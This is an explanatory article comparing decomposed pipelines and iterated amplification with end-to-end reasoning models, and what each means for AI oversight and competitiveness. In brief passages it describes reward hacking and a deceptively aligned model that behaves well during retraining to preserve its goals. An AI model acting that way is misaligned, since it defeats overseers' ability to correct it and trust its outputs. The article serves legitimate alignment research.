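# Explicit decomposition versus end-to-end reasoning models: which is more competitive, and what follows for AI oversight

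## What are explicit decomposition and end-to-end reasoning?

Explicit decomposition and end-to-end reasoning are two ways to get a language model to do a task that it cannot do well by answering immediately. In explicit decomposition, an engineer or a model splits the task into subtasks, separate runs of a model handle them, and the split is visible from outside any single run. An end-to-end reasoning model takes in the whole task at once and writes out one long stretch of reasoning before it answers, which its developers have trained it to do by rewarding correct final answers. The two approaches differ in accuracy, cost, and how much of the work a person can inspect. Researchers concerned with AI oversight care about the choice because of this last difference.

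### Calls, contexts and chains of thought

A language model is a program that continues text. In a model call, other software sends the model a piece of text, called the prompt, and the model returns more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The context of a call is all the text available to the model, which means the prompt plus whatever the model has already written in that call. If a program calls the model twice, nothing from the first call reaches the second unless the program copies it into the new prompt.

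A pipeline, or scaffold, is hand-written code and prompts that arrange several model calls into a fixed procedure. For example, one call might write an outline, ordinary code check it against certain criteria, and another call then write the document. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* (Schluntz and Zhang) calls these arrangements workflows because predefined code paths determine the order of steps. It reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use.

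A model's chain of thought is the intermediate text it writes before its answer, and the tokens in that text are called thinking tokens. Thinking tokens cost time and money, as a pipeline's extra calls do, so a fair test gives both systems the same budget, which is called a compute-matched comparison. People first obtained chains of thought by adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a study of one model's reasoning text, distinguishes this prompting from training models to reason before they answer. According to the paper, an ordinary model usually follows a single approach and cannot backtrack, whereas a reasoning model tries several and checks them along the way.

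Reinforcement learning on final outcomes produces models of the latter sort. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the simplest model there, R1-Zero, shows the mechanism with little else in the way. The developers start from a base model, one that has only learned to continue text. They give it a question whose answer they know, in mathematics or programming for instance, and draw 16 complete responses from it, each with a chain of thought followed by an answer. Fixed rules then score each response. Does the final answer match the known one, or does the code pass its tests? Has the model put its reasoning between the required markers? The training algorithm compares every response with the others in its group. If $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, its advantage is

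$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are right and earn one point each, and that all 16 follow the format. Each right response then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the right responses more probable and the wrong ones less probable, within limits on how much one update can change the model. DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps with 32 questions in each.

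The content of the reasoning is not graded in this procedure, either by people or by rules. A chain of thought that wanders gets the same reward as a tidy one if the final answer is right. DeepSeek's researchers chose this approach because they hypothesized that reasoning patterns specified by humans might keep the model from finding better ones.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

*Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a research organisation that wanted to use machine learning for deliberation, most clearly states the case for the opposite approach, explicit decomposition. In its thought experiment, you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, which is not enough if the question is about a field of physics you have never heard of. But you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that you get their answers at once. Each copy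 can delegate to 100 copies of its own. Two levels of delegation can provide 10,100 helpers and about 2,500 hours of work, though nobody spends more than 15 minutes or sees more than a fragment of the problem. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard reasoning in general can be broken into many small steps, each done without seeing the whole problem.

Ought was interested in the idea as a possible way to train AI systems. If people can break deliberation into small explicit tasks, a model can learn those tasks from human examples and be applied repeatedly to carry out the whole deliberation. In amplification, an overseer (the human, model or combination that judges a system's outputs) answers a question by delegating subquestions to copies of a model. In distillation, a single fast model is trained to reproduce the outputs of that slower, delegating system. The AI alignment researcher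 Paul Christiano built a proposal that alternates the two. The thought experiment does not establish whether small steps are enough, which is an empirical question. Some problems may require one person to keep many details in mind for longer than 15 minutes.

### One question, answered twice

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) at Ought applied decomposition to a question that readers of medical studies often have, which is whether a study used a placebo and, if so, what it was. A placebo is a sham treatment that looks like the real one but lacks its active ingredient, so that participants cannot tell which group they are in. Searching for the word "placebo" is not enough, because a full description is often scattered over several passages, and one paper in their collection mentions a placebo condition only to list the lack of one as a limitation. The example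 run they print is about a trial in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania in which whole communities received either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo.

Their pipeline takes two routes to the answer. One begins with the trial's arms, the groups that receive different treatments. To find the relevant passages, the program gives a model call two paragraphs at a time and asks which better answers the question of what the arms were, until it has a short list of the best. Another call receives the listed paragraphs and returns "Azithromycin, Placebo". Further calls describe each arm by the same method of ranking and answering. The next call receives only the names and descriptions of the two arms, not the paper, and answers that one of them looks like a placebo. A follow-up asks whether participants could tell which arm they were in. The model wrongly answers yes, even though the description it was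 given mentions an identical bottle. Since a placebo that people can recognise hardly counts as one, a rule then changes this route's verdict to "unclear".

The other route makes a separate call for each paragraph of the paper, with instructions to reason step by step and then answer. In one paragraph, the trial's researchers explain that the placebo was the liquid from the azithromycin suspension without the drug, bottled and labelled like the real thing, and the call for that paragraph returns yes. Fixed rules then combine the answers. The result is yes if at least one call returns yes and none returns no, and it is no otherwise. A last rule merges the two routes, and because one came out as yes and the other does not contradict it, the final classification is yes. For the description, the program ranks the paragraphs again and a call writes the answer from the best ones.

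In this system, the program gives each model call only a small piece of text. The engineers could train any step separately, given examples of good input and output for it, and in a related task Reppert and colleagues did train small classifiers to pick out relevant text. But they mostly improved the system by hand. They ran it on papers whose answers they knew, found the first step that went wrong, and rewrote or split that step. An observer can trace errors in the same way. The record shows the mistake about the identical bottles as a separate answer to a separate question, along with everything the model had in view when it gave that answer. An observer can also read the combining rules and see that one paragraph misread as "no" overrules all the others.

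In end-to-end reasoning, a single model works through the same paper. A present-day reasoning model can read the full text. In its chain of thought, it might find the methods section, name the two arms, identify the vehicle, consider whether participants could have seen through it, go back to the sentence about the labels, and answer. At each step, it can use the entire paper and everything it has written so far. The closest approach Reppert and colleagues tried was to put as much of the paper as would fit into a single prompt, ask the model to think step by step, and then ask for a verdict and a one-sentence description. Their model could handle only 4,096 tokens, including both prompt and output, so the end of a long paper could be missing. It also hadn't been trained to reason at length.

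Training such a model on this task would take a set of papers with known answers. Reppert and colleagues made theirs by having two hired workers answer each question and an Ought employee settle the final answer. The yes-or-no part is easy to score by rule, as in DeepSeek's recipe. The description is harder to score because two correct descriptions can have almost no words in common, so a person or another model has to judge them. DeepSeek avoided using learned judges for its reasoning tasks because long training tends to produce outputs that the judge scores highly but that aren't good, which is called reward hacking. Whichever judge is used, a model that guesses "yes" from the paper's title earns the same reward as one that found the sentence about the vehicle.

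An observer of the end-to-end version can check the answer against the paper and can read the chain of thought if the developer shows it. DeepSeek does, but OpenAI kept the reasoning of its first such model, o1, private. Reading the reasoning is a weaker check here than in the pipeline. Reppert and colleagues point out that nobody can verify from a chain of thought alone that the written reasoning was necessary for the answer, because the model had access to the whole problem throughout and could have reached the answer some other way. If one call writes the reasoning and another has to answer from that reasoning alone, without the original material, the reasoning must have contributed to the answer.

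### Four questions that place a system

Most real systems lie somewhere between the placebo pipeline and the single reasoning model. Four questions locate them.

Either an engineer or a model can choose how to split a task. In the placebo pipeline, an engineer chose the split before any paper came in. A prompted model can instead choose it while the system runs. Anthropic's guide describes an orchestrator, a central call that breaks a task down, hands the parts to other calls and combines their results. The guide recommends this for work such as programming, where the number of files that need changes can't be known in advance. The calls that carry out the parts, each in its own context, are subagents. In learned delegation, training has shaped the model's choice of when to delegate and what to delegate. In its 2022 essay *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, Ought treated splitting a task as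 another subtask, which a system could take over from its designer for the sake of scale.

**What information does each step get?** Under strict context isolation, a step gets only the inputs explicitly passed to it, a restriction that some alignment researchers also value for safety. At the other extreme, a step gets everything that came before. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the tradeoff. A single agent appends each action and its result to one growing history. In a multi-agent system, several model calls with their own contexts read one another's messages, and some information is lost when it is compressed into those messages. How much information each call gets then depends on which agents can message it. In the paper's centralised layout, the subagents exchange messages only with the orchestrator, while in the decentralised one every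 agent receives messages from every other.

**Does training reward the steps or only the outcome?** Ought described a spectrum between the two. For question-answering, one end is a network that learns to map questions straight to answers. At the other end, developers train separate networks to turn a question into search queries, search results into extracts and long answers into short ones, each from human examples or feedback on that step. OpenAI's WebGPT lies in between, because it kept the steps but learned its search queries from ratings of the final answer. MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess, has a part that looks like a model of the game's dynamics, but its developers trained all the parts jointly to win, so that part need not contain anything a person would recognise as a picture of the game. A step in a pipeline can likewise lose its meaning when it is trained on the outcome,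 even if the diagram of the system stays the same. Developers who train mainly on outcomes sometimes reward the reasoning too. For the full R1, the successor of R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language and a safety reward from a model that reads the reasoning as well as the answer.

Ordinary code between two calls, another model, the developer or the user can check the intermediate results. Reppert and colleagues add that a check can be used to repair the procedure, catch an error during a run, decide whether to trust an answer, or produce a training signal. In their own work, the developers did the checking and always had the right answer at hand. For a forecast or a piece of original research, no right answer is available, so the checker can judge a step only by whether it makes sense.

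| System | Who chooses the split | What each step sees | What training rewards | Who checks intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | An engineer, in advance | Only what the code passes to it | Nothing specific to the task, or each step by itself | Code between the calls; a developer reading the record |
| Orchestrator with subagents | A prompted model, during the run | Subagents: their assignment and their own work. Orchestrator: its plan and their reports | Usually nothing specific to the arrangement | The orchestrator; a person reading the messages |
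| Learned delegation | A trained policy | What the policy passes on | Typically the outcome of the whole task | The delegating model; a person reading the messages |
| Single chain of thought | The model, inside one call | Everything before it | The final outcome | The model, within the same context; afterwards, anyone who can read the chain |

Learned delegation and a prompted orchestrator can look identical from the outside, because in both, one call writes assignments and others report back. But a prompted orchestrator can be instructed to write assignments a person can follow, whereas training on the outcome favours whatever wording gets the task done, readable or not.

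An explicitly decomposed pipeline can also contain end-to-end reasoning. The placebo pipeline already had short chains of thought, since the call for each paragraph reasoned before it answered. If reasoning models replaced those calls, the system would still be a fixed pipeline with every input and output between steps on record, but each step would contain a long chain of thought that an engineer did not design. Reppert and colleagues wanted pipelines to remain competitive, meaning close to the best available alternative in performance and cost, and one way a designer can pursue that is to make the steps larger.

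## Why must an alignment proposal be competitive?

An alignment proposal is a plan for building an AI system that tries to do what people want. Developers have a reason to ignore such a plan if doing so gets them a better or cheaper system. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) therefore sets the goal of taking whatever AI system works, which he calls the benchmark, and using the same ingredients to build an "aligned analog" of it. The analog has to be nearly as efficient as the benchmark and remain so as the ingredients improve. If nobody finds one, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned systems grow in influence.

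In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano explained why people may be unable to decline the unsafe system. If handing work to AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, someone who dislikes the effects has no comparable alternative, and getting everyone to opt out together could be a very hard coordination problem. An overseer could instead reject only the proposals she can't follow, but she would permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for her. Christiano's example is an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with physics that nobody can follow.

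Christiano points out that you can easily avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so what matters is how much you sacrifice for safety. He wanted methods that need no extra engineering for each domain and little extra data or computation, with the share of resources spent on alignment falling towards zero as systems become more powerful. A hand-built pipeline fails the engineering requirement. Ought's placebo pipeline, for example, took repeated rounds of testing and rewriting, and it answers one question about one kind of paper. Christiano set such a high standard because people judge small sacrifices badly. Even when a plan is clearly uncompetitive because it forbids a useful technique, it is very hard to tell by how much, so a researcher who settles for "probably close enough" can easily be too optimistic.

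In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano (2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He limited its aim to finding analogues of two techniques: model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward without learning a model of its environment, and the method behind AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by combining search with learning. He was not trying to compete with other kinds of AI for the time being. DeepSeek's recipe scores whole responses and makes the better ones more probable. This is model-free reinforcement learning, so the end-to-end reasoning model is the kind of benchmark he had in mind.

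### Iterated amplification, step by step

Christiano's candidate for an aligned analogue is iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes it for tasks that no rule can score and no single person can perform or judge, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network.

The procedure needs an overseer H, at first a human, and a model M. H receives a question, asks M a fixed number of helpful subquestions one at a time, and then answers the original question. The combination of H and the copies of M is the amplified system, written Amp(M). In the distillation step, the developers train M to produce Amp(M)'s answer from the original question alone. M is now a better assistant, so H can use it to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

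One of the paper's test tasks shows why the repetition matters. The model M receives a rule for shuffling the numbers 1 to 64 and has to work out where a given number ends up after as many as 64 shuffles. H can split the question by asking M where the number is after 32 shuffles, and then where that new number goes after 32 more. This doesn't help at first, because M starts out answering at random. But H can answer a question about one shuffle without help, since it needs only one entry of the rule, and M learns to copy those answers. H can then answer questions about two shuffles by asking M twice about one, and M learns those answers too. Six of these doublings get from one shuffle to 64.

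Human time is expensive, so the developers train a second model to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers, and this model produces most of the training data. The second model has less to learn than M. In the experiments, ordinary supervised learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. Amplification learned all five test tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, using about twice the computation per question. But the overseer in these tests was a hard-coded algorithm, and Christiano and colleagues point out that the results give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

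Unlike DeepSeek's training, amplification does not need questions with known answers. H's way of choosing subquestions and weighing the replies implicitly defines a good answer, and M is supposed to learn that standard along with the skill. M could also learn by reinforcement learning, with Amp(M) supplying the reward.

### The cost of the tree and the ceiling of the tree

Suppose that an overseer always asks five subquestions, that whoever answers a subquestion asks five more, and that this goes on for four levels below the original question. Running the whole tree takes

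$$1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781$$

calls. In general, a tree with branching factor $b$ and depth $d$ takes $(b^{d+1}-1)/(b-1)$ calls, so a fifth level would raise the total to 3,906. No product could pay that much for every answer if a competitor pays for one call.

With distillation, developers never have to run the full tree, even during training. If $M_0$ can answer the simplest questions alone, they train $M_1$ on the answers H gives with help from $M_0$, then $M_2$ on the answers H gives with help from $M_1$, and so on. Each training example takes six calls, one for H and five for the model, because the model answers the subquestions directly. After four rounds, a single call to $M_4$ replaces the 781-call tree, to the extent that the training succeeded.

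The developers discard the decomposition at the end of training, and the model M does not have to follow it when reasoning. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage because solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. OpenAI gives the example of finding the shortest path between two points on a graph. Piecing a route together by hand from one-step deductions would take an exponential amount of effort, but the model can learn the direct algorithm from the pieces.

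But the tree still supplies M's training target, so the tree's accuracy limits M's. Suppose the full tree answers 60% of a set of hard questions correctly, while a model trained on final outcomes answers 90%. Perfect distillation gives a model that uses 1/781 of the tree's compute but still gets about 60%. It might do slightly better if the tree's errors are random, because training tends to average them out. Faster hardware would not close the remaining 30-point gap. That would take a better way of splitting the questions, a better overseer, or a tree whose accuracy improves with size.

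*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the theoretical limit of amplification. With unlimited data, model size and training time, a model that imitates Amp(M) converges on what Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a massive tree of humans who answer questions by consulting one another. If a person can always break a task that is too hard into easier ones, the tree can do whatever people want from advanced AI. But if some of those tasks need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, amplification can't do them, however well the distillation works.

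Decomposition can lose to the end-to-end model on a results table because it uses more compute or because its answers are worse, and these two cases call for opposite conclusions. Distilling a decomposition tree is promising if its answers are as good as the end-to-end model's but take hundreds of times the compute. It isn't promising if the answers are worse however much compute the tree uses.

### What counts as competitive

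Hubinger divides competitiveness into two parts. A proposal is training competitive if a team or group of teams with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. He thought that amplification by imitation would probably be training competitive for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control, where imitating human language teaches a model too little. His version could also fail for a reason unrelated to learning, because it includes safety inspections during training, and developers can't proceed if the models are too opaque ever to pass.

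In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if developers can create it about as soon. Which of these matters depends on how the future goes. If the first AI to reach some level of ability improves itself so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage, a project that finishes 100 days later loses, even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. If AI instead takes over the economy gradually over several decades, dates hardly matter, and the best combination of cost and performance wins. In a long struggle between rival factions, performance matters most because good advice is worth paying for.

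Kokotajlo rated iterated amplification as decently date-competitive but weaker on cost and performance. He called such ratings "hot takes" and gave no measurements. The 781 calls are a cost problem in his sense, and the ceiling is a performance problem in both his sense and Hubinger's. Hubinger's training competitiveness covers both money and delay. A claim that decomposition is or isn't competitive is therefore vague unless it specifies which kind of competitiveness it means.

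### Kokotajlo's dilemma

In iterated amplification, the safety plan determines what the model trains on. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this is a problem for all prosaic alignment proposals, including amplification. These proposals aim to make safe versions of current machine learning methods, on the assumption that those methods might be enough for human-level AI. Kokotajlo conjectures that the best AI will come from the best algorithms, trained towards the best objectives on the best data or in the best environments, and that a system missing any of these will be much less competitive.

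A developer with a safety plan then has two options. She can train a system from scratch on the plan's objective, such as imitating an amplified human. If the conjecture is right, this system will be worse than its rivals. Or she can train the best system she can by any means and afterwards retrain it to fit the plan. By then, though, the system may have goals that differ from hers, and it may behave well during retraining only to preserve those goals. Alignment researchers call such a system a deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer. Kokotajlo concluded that to make these plans competitive, developers must deliberately create a misaligned system and then hope to fix it.

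One commenter replied that amplification is a bet on language modelling. The bet is that text contains enough structure to teach all the high-level thinking one could want, and that the first highly advanced system can be poor at things like fine-grained control because its main job is to help build the next one. He thought the bet would probably succeed but that people should state it more often. A second commenter doubted that language modelling would be competitive, and preferred to train a capable agent together with a model that answers questions about what the agent knows, so that each update affects both.

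Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, would be nearly as good if it had learned to answer questions at the same time. A commenter replied that this is an empirical question, which depends on whether a model that does both needs to be only slightly larger than one that only plays, and whether joint training can find it in only slightly more time. The commenter guessed yes to both. Kokotajlo was more sceptical, because he doubted that mixing tasks from an unrelated domain into an existing training process would work. The commenter replied that the questions would be about StarCraft itself, and so would draw on the same concepts as playing it.

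Another commenter, John Maxwell, objected that a system trained only to predict text might not become an agent with goals, in which case the dilemma would not arise. Kokotajlo softened the post in response. In a later update he wrote that things had turned out mostly fine, since pretrained language models probably aren't agents, and that he should have doubted less.

That update is about pretrained models, but developers of reasoning models add reinforcement learning on final outcomes, which rewards whatever gets the right answer. If the conjecture holds here too, the penalty applies again to a model that only imitates a tree of overseers, and retraining an outcome-trained model to imitate the tree is the second horn of the dilemma. So the concession removed less of the problem than it seemed to at the time.

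### Yudkowsky's objections

Kokotajlo left open whether amplification would work if a developer accepted the penalty. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, doubted that it would. His *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) intersperses his criticisms with Christiano's replies.

He first disputed the claim that combining aligned parts gives an aligned whole. If you train many good people to carry out the individual steps of a computer program, their goodness does not pass into the program, because none of them can tell what it is doing. He imagined helpers who each work for one day, start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening, and asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that nobody can design without understanding calculus. He could see them succeeding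 only by operating a larger intelligence that they did not understand, and their good intentions would not control it.

Christiano replied that his argument does not rest on composition alone. In his view, particular optimization pressures cause misalignment, so the plan is to start with weak agents that are free of harmful optimization, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that if the helpers end up running a harmful optimizer, the plan is "back to square one". He thought the underlying disagreement was about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and wanted to settle it by finding simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the experiment. This is the factored cognition hypothesis, and both the safety and the performance of his plan depend on it.

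Yudkowsky also disputed the idea that iteration keeps adding ability. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that improves by repeated search and distillation, can keep getting better because the rules of Go determine who won. He asked readers to imagine instead a network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs, and a second network trained to jump straight to the state the first reaches after many steps. If the first stops improving after a while, so does the second, and there is no outside score to push it further. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for arbitrarily long, but he didn't consider this a strong objection because he expected humans to converge eventually on good enough answers.

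The next objection concerned imitation. If M copied a good human exactly, it would share the human's good intentions, but exact imitation is harder than outperforming the human. For example, it is harder to build a Go program that scholars can't distinguish from the historical master Shuusaku than one that beats him. An approximate copy could have harmful properties that no human inspector would notice. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he relied instead on a smarter overseer with some insight into the weaker model's thinking, and on techniques for finding situations in which a model would behave badly. He called both problems hard, and said he would be largely convinced he was doomed if either proved impossible.

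The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano over performance penalties bears most directly on competitiveness. One scheme they had discussed for making an untrusted model reliable was to train a million varied predictors and compare them, which Yudkowsky counted as a millionfold performance penalty. He could be interested in a slowdown closer to 20 to 1. Christiano was stricter and thought that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". He had several ideas for reducing the penalty, but had already become pessimistic about one of them, representing the predictors implicitly in a single model. Yudkowsky also thought it extremely plausible that the added difficulties of alignment would together delay a careful team by two years, which in Kokotajlo's terms is a failure of date-competitiveness.

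Neither persuaded the other. Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme can't produce an aligned powerful AI unless you already have one. Christiano accepted most of the difficulties as real, but thought that rival approaches to alignment would run into them too. He wanted to settle by experiment whether thinking can be split up. The toy tasks of the same year give little guidance on this, since an algorithm did the splitting.

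### Authentic and competitive

Ought wanted much the same thing as Christiano but kept more of the decomposition. It required a system that reasons in the open to be authentic, meaning that its reasoning is legible, complete and causally responsible for its conclusions, and competitive, meaning that its results are at least as good as those of end-to-end systems. Ought used factored cognition to meet the first requirement, because a step that can't see the larger context can't reach the conclusion by reasoning that isn't recorded.

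Fully distilled amplification fails this test of authenticity. Once the developers have trained M to answer questions directly, nobody can see which subquestions M relied on, if any. Christiano's plan relies on the training process and the overseer for safety, while Ought's relies on a record that a person can inspect after every run. Keeping that record requires running every call. A developer can distil individual steps, as Reppert and colleagues did when they trained small classifiers to pick out relevant text. Each call then takes less compute, but a tree of 781 steps still needs 781 calls.

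Ought's definition of competitive mentions results but not price, so a slow and expensive system could in principle satisfy it. It also leaves out a rival that a commenter on Christiano's prize post pointed out. A plan that splits tasks into very small pieces for safety has to compete with versions of itself that use larger pieces, as well as with end-to-end models. Larger pieces let each step use more of the context. If they work better, developers will be tempted to keep enlarging them, which moves more of the reasoning inside a single call, where it isn't recorded.

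### What would show that decomposition falls short

Christiano's approach would fail most directly if some important parts of thinking are too big for a model to learn safely from a human and nobody can safely decompose them. He listed this among the obstacles that he thought "might totally kill" the approach. A commenter on the prize post suggested creative insight as a candidate. After hours or years of work on a problem, a solution comes to mind, and the person can't say what search produced it, so they can't write subquestions for it.

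An experiment would suggest that decomposition is uncompetitive if, on a task people care about, trees stopped improving at some accuracy, whatever their depth and number of calls, while an end-to-end model did better. One pipeline losing one benchmark is much weaker evidence, since the engineer may have split the task badly or had a smaller budget. The trend across model generations matters more, because Christiano's goal was an analogue that stays close as the ingredients improve. A large gap today is compatible with that goal if it shrinks with each generation, but a widening gap is not. How well hand-built pipelines have kept up with better models is therefore evidence about alignment plans.

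If decomposition falls short, the size of the shortfall still matters. Christiano wrote in his 2017 slides that without an aligned analogue we face a legal and political problem, and that its difficulty depends on how close we came to building one. Governments could require investment in alignment or restrict which systems companies may deploy. He expected society to accept some sacrifice for this, but thought such rules would be hard to enforce within a country and harder between countries, since a country that holds back its own AI industry risks being overtaken by a less careful one. Kokotajlo likewise allowed that uncompetitive schemes could be useful alongside very successful lobbying against more dangerous systems, but added that such lobbying is also hard.

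Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* sets a lower bar. Its definition of a solution does not require developers to keep pace with extremely incautious actors, and Carlsmith wants to preserve the option of giving up some of AI's benefits for safety. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano worked when Filan interviewed him, now pursues a different technical programme, which tries to estimate mechanistically how often a model would cause a catastrophe. ARC still wants the "alignment tax", the extra cost of using the aligned system, to be "manageable". How large a tax is manageable depends on the rules as well as the technology. If a regulator required anyone using AI to review medical trials to keep an inspectable record of each step, a system like the placebo pipeline would have to beat only other inspectable systems in that market. Developers elsewhere could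 still use the end-to-end model.

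## Did better models overtake engineered pipelines?

Christiano asked for an aligned system that stays close to the best alternative as models improve. Several contests between 2024 and 2026 give some idea of whether pipelines can do that. In each, engineers built a pipeline around one model, and a newer model later attempted the same kind of task without it. Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, had predicted the outcome in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Drawing on decades of work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he argued that building human knowledge into a system helps for a while but eventually loses to general methods that can use more computation, such as learning and search.

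The claim that better models overtake pipelines may mean that a new model working alone beats the pipeline engineers built around an older model, or, more strongly, that the new model would gain nothing from a pipeline of its own. If the weaker claim is true, a company can retire its old pipeline, but only the stronger claim would remove the performance reason for keeping reasoning in separate calls that people can inspect. Both claims are compatible with a pipeline improving a fixed model, as pipelines often did by a wide margin in the cases below.

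### Competitive programming

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school students. In 2024 it had six problems, worth 600 points in total, and allowed 50 submissions per problem. Each problem has several subtasks that put different limits on the input, so a program that is too slow for the hardest subtask can still earn points on the others.

For that contest, OpenAI trained its reasoning model o1 further on programming and wrote a procedure around it. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the combined system, called o1-ioi. Engineers first made a separate version of each problem for every subtask, removing the information about the other subtasks. The model then wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask (another passage gives 10,000 for each problem). Because the hidden tests that decide the score were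 not available, the model also wrote generators of random test inputs, and validators that checked whether an input obeyed the subtask's limits. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, ran the programs on 256 such inputs, and grouped programs with identical outputs.

A scoring rule then ranked the programs by combining a learned estimate of quality with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public examples. The engineers tuned the rule's weights by simulating submissions on earlier years' problems. Finally, the system submitted the best program from the best group, working from the hardest subtask to the easiest.

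o1-ioi scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, placing it in the 49th percentile of contestants. Fifty submissions chosen at random would have earned 156 on average, so the selection rules added about 57 points. OpenAI calculated that the model would have scored 362 with 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. So the model had written programs good enough for gold, but the pipeline did not select them.

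OpenAI later ran o3, the next model in the series, on the same six problems. It gave o3 each problem whole, drew 1,024 programs per problem, and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. o3 scored 395.64. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, and compared the two programs' outputs. OpenAI points out that this partly reproduces the hand-written procedure for o1-ioi. o3 learned to make this check through reinforcement learning.

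Ratings on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, allow a comparison of each addition to the system.

| System | Codeforces rating | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | Baseline without training to reason |
| o1-preview | 1258 | Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought |
| o1 | 1673 | Further training |
| o1-ioi, the model alone | 1807 | Extra reinforcement learning on programming |
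| o1-ioi with a simple filter | 2092 | Rejects programs that fail the public tests |
| o1-ioi with the full procedure | 2214 | Adds the rest of the selection strategy |
| o3 | 2724 | More reinforcement learning, no hand-written procedure |

The procedure raised a fixed model's rating by 407 points, 285 of them from the simple filter. The next model then beat the whole system by 510 points. This is good evidence for the modest claim, though OpenAI evaluated o3 on the olympiad problems after the event. OpenAI concluded that o3's own techniques "eliminated the need" for the hand-built pipeline. That is true for winning a gold medal, but OpenAI did not report a run of o3 inside the old procedure, so its results leave the strong claim untested. OpenAI also still drew over a thousand o3 attempts per olympiad problem and chose among them by a rule, so the result did not come from a single chain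 of thought.

### Olympiad mathematics

Google DeepMind's pipeline for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) split the work by subject and by language. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people first translated the six problems by hand into formal language, in which a computer can check each step of a proof. AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning method, took algebra and number theory. It searched for proofs in the formal language Lean and kept training during the contest on variations of the problems that it generated itself. AlphaGeometry 2, which paired a language model with a symbolic engine that derives geometric facts by rule, proved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the translation.

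Together the two systems solved four problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of gold. They solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. They needed up to three days for some of the others, whereas students have two sessions of 4.5 hours.

A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Google's Gemini model, solved five of the six problems in the 2025 olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it worked directly from the official problem statements, wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and finished within 4.5 hours. An OpenAI model solved the same five problems and got the same score (Willison, 2025).

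The scores alone are weak evidence of improvement, since the two years had different problems and the seven-point difference is the value of one problem. The bigger change is that nobody had to translate the problems, and computation took hours instead of days. Google's 2025 system did have internal structure, however, using "parallel thinking" to explore several solutions at once and combine them before answering. Google had also trained this version on additional theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions to consult, and put general hints about olympiad problems in its instructions. An outside observer sees one system that takes in a problem and returns a proof, but the system still searches over alternatives internally.

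The 2024 pipeline also produced proofs that Lean could check mechanically, an advantage that the scores don't measure. The 2025 proofs needed human graders, who found most of them easy to follow, according to the IMO's president. Developers who need machine-checkable proofs therefore still have a reason to build formal provers, which have kept improving since 2024.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The solver gets two guesses. The organisation ARC Prize tests systems on puzzles it keeps private, and publishes each system's score and running cost.

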